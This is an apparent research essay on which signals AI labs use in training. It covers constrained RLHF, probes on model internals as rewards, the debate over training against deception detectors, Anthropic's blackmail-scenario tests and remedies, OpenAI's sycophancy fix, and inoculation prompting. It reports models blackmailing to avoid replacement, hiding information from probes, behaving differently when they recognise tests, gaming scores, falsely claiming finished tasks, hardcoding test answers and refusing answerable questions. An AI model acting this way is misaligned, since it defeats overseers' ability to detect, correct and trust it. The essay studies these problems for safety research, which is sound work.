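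Constrained training is also sensitive to errors in the cost model. A cost model that has learned to associate harm with alarming words may assign a high cost to a harmless answer, such as a reply to "How to kill the lights", a question from Meta's tests for needless refusals. A false alarm lowers the reward under either a fixed weight or a constraint, but under a constraint, enough false alarms can also push the measured average cost over the limit. This increases the multiplier, which makes the model being trained more cautious on every kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues' final cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, still disagreed with about one safety label in seven. Better cost models would help, but they would also improve an ordinary weighted penalty.

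Much of the later research tries to guarantee that models meet their safety limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the constraint on the average with one that must hold with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model run during training to meet the limits. That would protect the people who give feedback on unfinished models, but a lab can protect the public by testing the model before release.

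These guarantees are only as good as the cost score, since a model can stay within a limit on measured harm while producing harm that the cost model misses. Some of the tests also used models much smaller than those in production. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its constrained method on a language model with 70 million weights, a thousandth the size of the Llama model in Meta's experiments. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes. A lab might find that convenient, but using it wouldn't count as adopting a training method.

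### What labs kept

Labs have used separate scores for harm. Han and colleagues gave safety a fixed weight, OpenAI's rule-based rewards add weighted scores for following a safety policy, and MAI-Thinking-1 combines weighted penalties with a safety gate. Labs seem not to have adopted the multiplier that adjusts itself during training. The separate scores may not have come from Safe RLHF, since Dai and colleagues themselves cite DeepMind's Sparrow as an earlier system that used different reward models for different properties.

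Labs also kept limits on harm, but outside the training objective. Microsoft AI and Meta both required new models to pass safety tests before release. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was effective at keeping the model from over-optimizing for heart reactions. A team that trains with several weights and releases the most helpful model that passes its safety tests is solving the constrained problem by hand. This is slower because each weight needs its own training run, but the team can base the limit on tests it trusts more than a cost model and check for needless refusals at the same time.

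Constrained reinforcement learning counts against the claim that a training signal is sufficient for adoption. Safe RLHF came with labels, a cost model and a loss function, yet labs don't appear to have adopted it. This is a weaker counterexample than process rewards, because DeepSeek rejected the step scores themselves, whereas labs do train on harm scores and have left out only an automatic rule for weighting them.

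## Why do labs leave some available signals unused?

DeepSeek gave up process rewards because they cost too much and were easy to hack. But a lab could have a reason to leave out a signal that works. Interpretability researchers have begun to turn a model's internal activity into a reward, and some people who worry about AI safety want labs to keep these rewards out of training. They hope to use interpretability tools to check whether training has gone wrong, and they expect the tools to stop working once a model has trained against them.

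### How a model's internals become a score

When a language model processes a text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these numbers, for example whether a claim is false. The simplest kind calculates

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. If $w\cdot h+b$ comes to 2, the probe gives the claim an 88% chance of being false.

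Researchers have mostly used probes to study and monitor models. But a probe returns a number for any text, so it supplies a training signal even if its inventors never meant it to.

Labs already use a training signal similar to a probe's score. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with such signals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). In the comments, one participant remarked that a reward model with a linear head is basically a probe, because it calculates its score as a weighted sum of the activations in the network's last layer. But developers train the whole reward model to produce that score, and it is a separate network from the model it scores. A probe may read the model being trained, so training could change what the probe reads.

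### Three ways into training

The most direct way to use a probe is to add its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\mu\,p(h_\theta)$$

When a lab trains a model to lower a deception probe's score, the gradient passes through the probe, so every weight receives information about how to lower that score. Suppose the model represents deception in one activation, $h_1$, and the probe reads only $h_1$. Training can lower the score by making the model less deceptive, or by moving that information to another activation, $h_2$, where the probe can't detect it. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, concedes that naive versions of this method teach the model to fool the probe.

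Developers can instead subtract the score from the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,p$$

The update rule treats $p$ like any other reward. It makes answers with high probe scores less likely, but carries no information about which activations produced those scores. Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's answers. Moving deception from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in the trained model then does not lower the score, because the copy's activations depend only on the text.

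The third way, steering, changes the activations during training, usually by adding a vector that represents some trait. Developers may add a vector for a trait they don't want, such as flattery. If the training examples flatter the user more than the model normally would, ordinary training makes the model more flattering. With the flattery vector added, the model already matches the examples fairly well, so training changes its weights less. Developers then remove the vector when training ends. Nanda and others have also tried deleting an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning, which he reports "seems to somewhat work".

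### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire's main demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used a probe as a reward to train Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims (hallucinations). Checking facts is slow and expensive, so labs can't easily reward accuracy in long answers the way they reward a correct sum.

The team had Gemma answer questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them using web search. The team used these labels to train one probe to locate claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a reply to match. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the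 retractions and corrections.

The reward was the probe's score multiplied by two other scores, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigned. A correction that scored well on the probe but made no sense received little reward, much as in OpenAI's reward for GPT-5. Because retractions are easier to learn than corrections, the team also used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma.

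The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only a small part of this came from Gemma writing more accurate answers by itself:

| Source of the reduction | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13% |

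For every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the complete system leaves 42, while the trained model without the probes leaves 90. The complete system also generates 32 possible replies to each alarm and uses the probes to choose among them. Even the untrained Gemma cut false claims by about 31% when the team gave it the same alarms and inserted its corrections, so roughly half of the headline result required no reinforcement learning. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma dealt properly with 58% of those.

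The savings are more impressive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. These figures exclude the initial labelling, which still needed Gemini. Asking Gemma to grade its own replies would also cost little, but it worked less well. Replies that the probes selected from 256 candidates succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma selected. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its errors that it couldn't use when asked directly.

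Training had few obvious side effects. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after, so it hadn't just learned to say less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes and had them marked correct. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

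Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanied the paper, also reports that the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They selected equally good corrections whether they used its activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point". The result is encouraging, but using the frozen copy during training had removed the model's most direct incentive to hide anything. The team also never trained Gemma for or against the probes that detect false claims. The fact that the probes still worked is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a deception detector if a lab penalised the model whenever the detector flagged it.

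### Inspecting the data before training

Interpretability can also show what a dataset is likely to teach. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a team that included several of the same researchers studied Dolci, an open set of preferred and rejected answers from the developers of the Olmo models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept, and looked for features more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

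One version of the method gives a feature +1 for a pair of answers if it appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. It then compares the average in one group of pairs with the average elsewhere:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}_{\text{inside the group}}-\text{mean}_{\text{outside the group}}$$

Suppose a refusal feature averages −0.30 in answers to dangerous requests and +0.05 in all other answers. The difference is −0.35, so training on this data will probably make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

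Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed in the model's answers. A second version, which looks for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their smaller effect is not surprising. The tool had found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model became worse at refusing them. It had also found examples that taught the model to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, and to add links to answers on sensitive topics, though most of the links were invented.

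So far, this is a diagnosis, and it doesn't supply a training signal. But the same features can also change the reward. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, developers can train on

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

and reverse the sign for a concept they want more of. Bhalla and colleagues compared this with filtering the data, steering, and "inoculation prompting", which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the prompt. To restore the lost refusals, they tried several of these methods on four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Changing the reward was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

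The methods worked less well on narrow behaviours. The team tried to prevent four, and the best method for each reduced it, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Flattery about physics may be too closely connected to other flattery for a method to remove it separately, and the model had already learned plenty of flattery before this stage of training. A lab that wanted to fix such a problem might find it simpler to write better data.

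### The case for keeping detectors out of training

Suppose a model gives deceptive answers 10% of the time and a probe catches 90% of them, so it raises an alarm on 9% of all answers. A lab trains against the probe, and the alarm rate falls to 0.09%. The model may now be deceptive in only 0.1% of its answers, if the probe still catches 90% of them. Or it may be deceptive as often as before, and the probe now catches only 0.9% of those answers. The alarm rate is the same in both cases. The lab could distinguish them with a held-out test, meaning a detector it had kept out of training.

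Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes two well-known versions of this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in 2022 that optimising against an interpreted thought "optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique", because it would make the tools fail when people most need them.

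Byrnes agrees with both of them about straightforward uses in language models. He makes an exception for a system that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires, as he thinks the human brain does. A detector would read the beliefs, and its reward would change only the desires, so training would put no direct pressure on what the detector reads. Language models don't have this separation. Byrnes later added that even his preferred design could go wrong by chance. If a model deceives people in ten answers and the detector misses one, that answer gets a higher reward than the other nine, and training makes answers like it more likely. The same could happen with a probe on a frozen copy.

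Labs state a similar policy for a model's written reasoning, which they generally avoid rewarding for its content. OpenAI hid this reasoning from the reward model during reinforcement learning, according to its 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, so that training would be less likely to encourage deceptive reasoning. The reward model could easily have graded the reasoning along with the answer, but OpenAI chose not to use that signal.

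### Would training really ruin the detectors?

Nanda replies that nobody knows yet, and that researchers should find out. All training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want. By convention, labs apply this pressure to behaviour and not to written reasoning, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid applying it to a model's internals. He also thinks internals may reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it knew someone was watching.

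He expects the risk to depend on the method and the target. Training usually finds the easiest way to improve the score, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. He worries more about probes that developers repeatedly retrain to keep up with the model, because these reward the model for becoming hard to probe at all. If the probe is fixed, researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. He would expect little harm to anyone's ability to detect deception if a lab used a probe to make a model write tidier code.

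Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence that using a steering vector in training can weaken it. When they steered the model towards refusal on the preferred answers during training, the refusal vector had less effect on the finished model, and recomputing it restored only part of that effect. Steering on the rejected answers instead, which removed the pressure to learn the opposite, left the vector more usable. This supports Nanda's view that the details matter, though a vector that changes behaviour is a different tool from a detector meant to catch a model hiding something.

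McGrath proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that use little enough compute to run on every example, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He acknowledges that if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how networks store information, they could all fail at once on a model that stops fitting that assumption.

 

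One commenter objected that training on internals, unlike training on behaviour, leaves a lab with nothing further back to check. A lab that trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning behind it, and the activations behind that. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that some may still work when others break. He also doubts that interpretability is a dependable test yet, since he knows of no lie detector for language models that he would trust.

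### Is the engineering too hard?

Nanda thought a more practical obstacle would keep labs from using these signals soon. Labs have heavily optimised their training software, and he expected changing it to use a model's internals would be "a massive pain". A lab would make the change only for a large benefit, because mistakes in a big training run are very expensive.

One commenter asked why a lab couldn't run a probe on each answer and use its score in the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". The lab would have to read the activations while the model writes, or process each answer a second time. Some readers thought even that was too pessimistic, and one replied that the change would take "at most a few days", since a probe needs hardly any memory or computation. Labs already add many kinds of feedback to post-training.

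Nanda's critics seem closer to the truth about rewards. Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model is much like running another reward model, and large labs already run several. Steering and passing gradients through a probe both change the training step itself, so Nanda's objection is stronger there. He also pointed out that an outside company like Goodfire can't do the hardest parts, which are making a method work on a lab's software and finding the right recipe for its model.

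Another objection was that labs won't hold back for long. A commenter expected them to use any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has shown that it teaches models to hide things, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily run such a test, but that they would also have to show that the damaged tools had been useful.

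### What labs use these tools for now

Anthropic's documented uses of interpretability are mostly monitoring and investigation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has moved from seeking a complete account of how networks work to doing research that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading their activations more urgent. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

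*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. If Anthropic had trained the model to avoid such descriptions, the auditors would have learned very little from their absence.

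Goodfire has also built detectors for use as monitors, such as the probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect reward hacking in real time. A monitor like this can still influence training if staff fix the tasks it flags, as Microsoft AI did when its own monitor found loopholes. Those fixes create some pressure for the model to evade the detector, but much less than penalizing every answer it flags.

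None of this proves that labs are deliberately withholding probe rewards. Lindsey's concern about reliability would be a reason to keep probes out of training even if nobody needed them for a held-out test, and the engineering may not yet be worth the effort. Nanda's distinction between targets suggests a way to check for deliberate withholding. A lab that wants to protect its detectors could still use probes to reward tidy code while keeping deception probes out of training, whereas a lab that finds the engineering too hard would train with neither kind of probe. Microsoft AI's recipe describes no probes of any kind.

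## How have evaluations changed training without supplying a reward?

A lab that keeps a test out of its training runs may still train its next model differently because of the result. Staff may find a gap and fill it with new data. They may train on similar tasks or use the test's score as a reward. Or they may train several versions of a model and use the test to choose one.

Suppose the toy model that learned 7 × 8 takes a multiplication test and gets every problem with a two-digit number wrong. Staff might notice that its training data stopped at 9 × 9 and write lessons on larger numbers. They might train it on hundreds of problems like those on the test. Or they might try 20 training recipes and keep the one that scores best, without learning why the others did worse.

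The best-documented case is Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, because the company compared the results of filling the gap in its training with those of training on scenarios like the test.

### A test for blackmail

In the main scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will replace it later that day with a system with the opposite goal, and that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to do anything harmful, but it can send emails without approval.

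Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail would look like the model's only option. Colleagues had apparently failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Of the 16 models tested from several companies, 12 blackmailed Kyle in more than half of their runs. The rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

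A language model classified each transcript, with some simple text matching, so a training run could have used the classifications as a training signal. But Anthropic presented the test as an early warning about models with more autonomy, and had seen no such behaviour in real use.

### Finding the cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded. The researchers considered three explanations for the behaviour. Claude's safety training might have encouraged it by mistake. Training in other areas, such as programming, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

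The team now thinks the misbehaviour came mostly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting through tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effects of safety training were partly tied to the Claude character. A smaller model's behaviour improved when the team gave it more reinforcement learning, but that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence that training on programming and other skills did not contribute to the misbehaviour.

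In one fix based directly on the diagnosis, the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing reinforcement learning tasks, most of them harmful requests in a chat. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Even so, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the misalignment tests. The evaluation led the team to change only the prompts, which don't count as a training signal.

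### Training on scenarios like the test

The team had begun with a more obvious method. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. An AI judge kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. Every example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation, yet the rate of misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. (These rates are averages over three kinds of scenario, namely blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so they aren't comparable with the 79% above.)

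Anthropic already had a training signal that it could apply to the problem, the preference model it used for RLHF, but filtering the transcripts with that model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude itself at the time, was a poor judge of good behaviour in such situations.

Training on better answers made a much larger difference, reducing misalignment to about 3%. To produce them, the team added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and then removed it before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation, while the old ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also generates answers with its safety policy in the prompt and removes the policy before training.

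The team then built a dataset much less like the test. In this dataset, the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval for automated defences. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment in the tests |
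|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with better reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size, and the model trained on the advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a final step, Claude rewrote the answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

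Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. The results fit this idea, but the rewritten answers were probably better in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

The team next taught the constitution itself through synthetic document fine-tuning, training a base model on AI-written texts that resembled its pretraining data. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories about AIs that behave well. Many of these stories narrated the AI's reasoning and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but none targeted blackmail.

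With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The models had otherwise been trained only a little on ordinary chats, so they started out worse than Claude Sonnet 4's average. In another experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because a lab would otherwise have to repeat the treatment at the end.

The team also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Models learned the facts less well from the conversations. The team suspects that a model picks up knowledge mainly from documents, and that a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

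Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In document training, the model learns to predict the text, as in pretraining, and no grader scores its answers. Anthropic's use of them therefore counts against the narrow version of the necessity claim, but not the wider one, because each document supplies the words that the model should predict.

### A good score on a familiar test

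Kutasov and colleagues warn against training on scenarios like those in the test. Doing so lowered the measured rate of misalignment but did not improve results on held-out automated audits. They call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

Anthropic trained two production models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Leike's statement that agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards is true of the test scores, but those scores don't reflect this difference between the models.

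People outside Anthropic had less information when the model came out. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts, and an improvement of more than 50% since Claude Sonnet 4 on an overall measure of misaligned behaviour in automated audits. This improvement doesn't necessarily contradict the later warning, because Anthropic had changed many other parts of the training between the two models. The warning rests on experiments that isolated the effect of the test-like scenarios.

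The system card did include a possible sign of trouble, since in about 13% of the audit transcripts Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked suspicious or like a test. Anthropic expected this to be related to its harmlessness training, which now covered behaviour similar to what the audit tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own scenarios and found such remarks in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

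The model's recognition that it was being tested also seems to have affected the results. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal features that responded to how artificial these scenarios were. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more.

By the time of Haiku 4.5, Anthropic no longer trusted the test enough to publish its full results. The company explains in the model's system card, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that the model often showed that it recognised the scenarios. The suite contained many variants of only three stories. Training on similar material had probably made them easier to recognise, though Anthropic hasn't shown that it did.

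A test can mislead even if nobody trains on anything like it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

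### Choosing between 20 recipes

A lab that uses a test only to choose between finished models puts much less pressure on it, but also learns much less from it. If the lab trains 20 models with different recipes and keeps the best, the test has picked out one option from 20. That carries at most

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits},$$

or about as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers. By comparison, suppose a reinforcement learning run samples 128 answers to one prompt and a checker finds a quarter of them correct. Those verdicts can carry up to 104 bits, and they identify which answers to make more likely. Staff can learn far more than 4.3 bits from an evaluation if they read the transcripts and work out what went wrong, as Anthropic did, but then they are doing more than picking a winner.

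The same small number also limits how misleading the winner's score can be. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied what happens when people report the most impressive of many results. If the random errors in the scores are roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average overestimate is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where $I$ measures how much the choice depends on those errors. For 20 equally good recipes, $I$ is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner's score will on average be too high by at most 4.9 points. A fresh test would remove this bias.

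*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a test to select models is much safer than training on it. Suppose 10% of a lab's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. A lab that discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If the lab instead trains each model to pass, and misaligned models can easily learn to, the chance probably stays near 10%.

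How much selection helps depends heavily on how many ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. A commenter pointed out that the ideas are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard enough that none of them works, every model that passes is misaligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, so a lab has to decide which ones to train on and which to hold back.

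AI agents can now run this kind of search much faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods for small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training, and a separate program gave the agents its scores but no test questions. For each of ten problems, such as flattery and deception, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for. That didn't hold when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, so it helps to select on several different tests at once.

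The agents also discovered the weakness that Russo and Zou describe. The researchers flagged 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them the agents retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The best result for each problem was selected from roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Identifying one method out of 150 takes only 7.2 bits of information, but the agents saw the scores after each attempt and used them to design the next one, so more information than that passed from the tests into the training.

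In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Searching by test score can apparently come fairly close to the released model's result, but Anthropic did not train the released model this way.

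### OpenAI turns a complaint into a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

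An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was already researching related problems. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave these numerical results more weight than the testers' warning and released the model. The warning was correct, and within days OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem and then restored the previous version.

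OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to its core training techniques. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, by grading its responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In an early trial with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The trial is better evidence because it didn't rely on conversations chosen in advance. But the GPT-5 system card doesn't state whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the measurements. If it did, the model may have learned to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses.

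OpenAI dealt with deception in a similar way. Its o3 model had sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. For GPT-5's reasoning model, staff built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with broken browsing tools, the deception rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. With missing images, it fell from 87% to 9%.

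The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions that other researchers had published. The share that the model correctly declined to answer rose from 44% to 53%. Anthropic also saw the largest gains on tests most like the training tasks. But AbstentionBench may be harder, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

### A result that apparently changed nothing

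Labs also publish bad results without acting on them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that accuracy on one part of a standard bias test, where the text contains the answer, fell from 88% to 81% to 72% from one recent Claude model to the next. When Opus 4.8 got a question wrong, it nearly always said the answer could not be determined. Anthropic regarded this as harmless over-caution.

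That may well be right, since the model showed almost no bias. But the case fits poorly with the claim that supplying a training signal is enough for a method to be adopted. Each question has a known answer, so a lab could easily write similar questions and reward correct replies. That signal would have been reliable, but Anthropic apparently saw no reason to use it.

Unused results like this one are probably more common than the published cases suggest, because labs have more reason to write about a test that helped them fix a problem than about one they ignored.

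### Did these evaluations become training signals?

OpenAI built its sycophancy test in response to a complaint from users, then added the test's score to the reward. The score's use in training is roughly what the training-signal hypothesis would predict. But the complaint prompted OpenAI to act before the score existed, so this case counts mildly against the claim that a training signal is necessary for adoption.

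Anthropic's case is a stronger counterexample, because the blackmail test produced both a verdict on each transcript, which was the closest it came to a training signal, and a finding about what the safety training lacked, which supplied no signal. Anthropic used scenarios like those in the test to train two released models, then stopped. The finding has influenced the training of every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

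As a defender of the hypothesis could point out, the advice and the documents were training data, and Anthropic couldn't have acted on the finding without them. But the test didn't supply that data. It gave Anthropic a reason to write it. The finding was easy to use because Claude could write, revise and filter millions of words of training material. A finding that nobody knows how to turn into examples or tasks would probably have had much less effect.

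Kutasov and colleagues describe what is now a standard process at Anthropic: staff form a theory about the cause of a problem, test it, look for a remedy that improves a held-out evaluation, and then apply the remedy in a large training run. The evaluation result thus helps decide which data and tasks the run will contain. As with automated auditing, Anthropic hasn't strictly absorbed the evaluation, so the hypothesis can be read as fully intact. On that reading, though, the necessity claim misses much of the evaluation's influence.

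## Have theoretical ideas entered training without supplying a reward?

Inoculation prompting, one of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues compared, changes the training prompts but not the answers or their rewards. It grew out of the hypothesis that training a model on examples of unrequested cheating may teach it to cheat in general, but that it may learn only to follow instructions if the prompts asked for the cheating. Developers who can't remove the bad examples can therefore add a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts.

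### Asking the model to cheat

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with coding problems. One prompt asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and includes a test in which the function should return 2 for the input 10. The answer in the training data is a function that always returns 2, which passes the test but gives the wrong result for 9.

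A model fine-tuned on many answers that copy the expected result from the test into the code learns to do the same. To inoculate it, developers keep those answers but add an instruction to every training prompt, asking for code that works on the given test case and fails on all other inputs. When they drop the instruction after training, the model is more likely to solve a new problem correctly than one trained without it.

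The one-weight model from the 7 × 8 example suggests why this might work. With a step size of 1, fine-tuning on an answer moves the weight by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time on the plain prompt and 90% of the time when the prompt requests it. An example of cheating then moves the weight by 0.95 with the plain prompt, but by only 0.1 with the inoculated one. Wichers and colleagues give much the same explanation, that training does little to teach the habit to a model that already cheats on request. The instruction doesn't make the useful parts of the answer, such as correct Python syntax, much easier to predict, so the model can still learn those.

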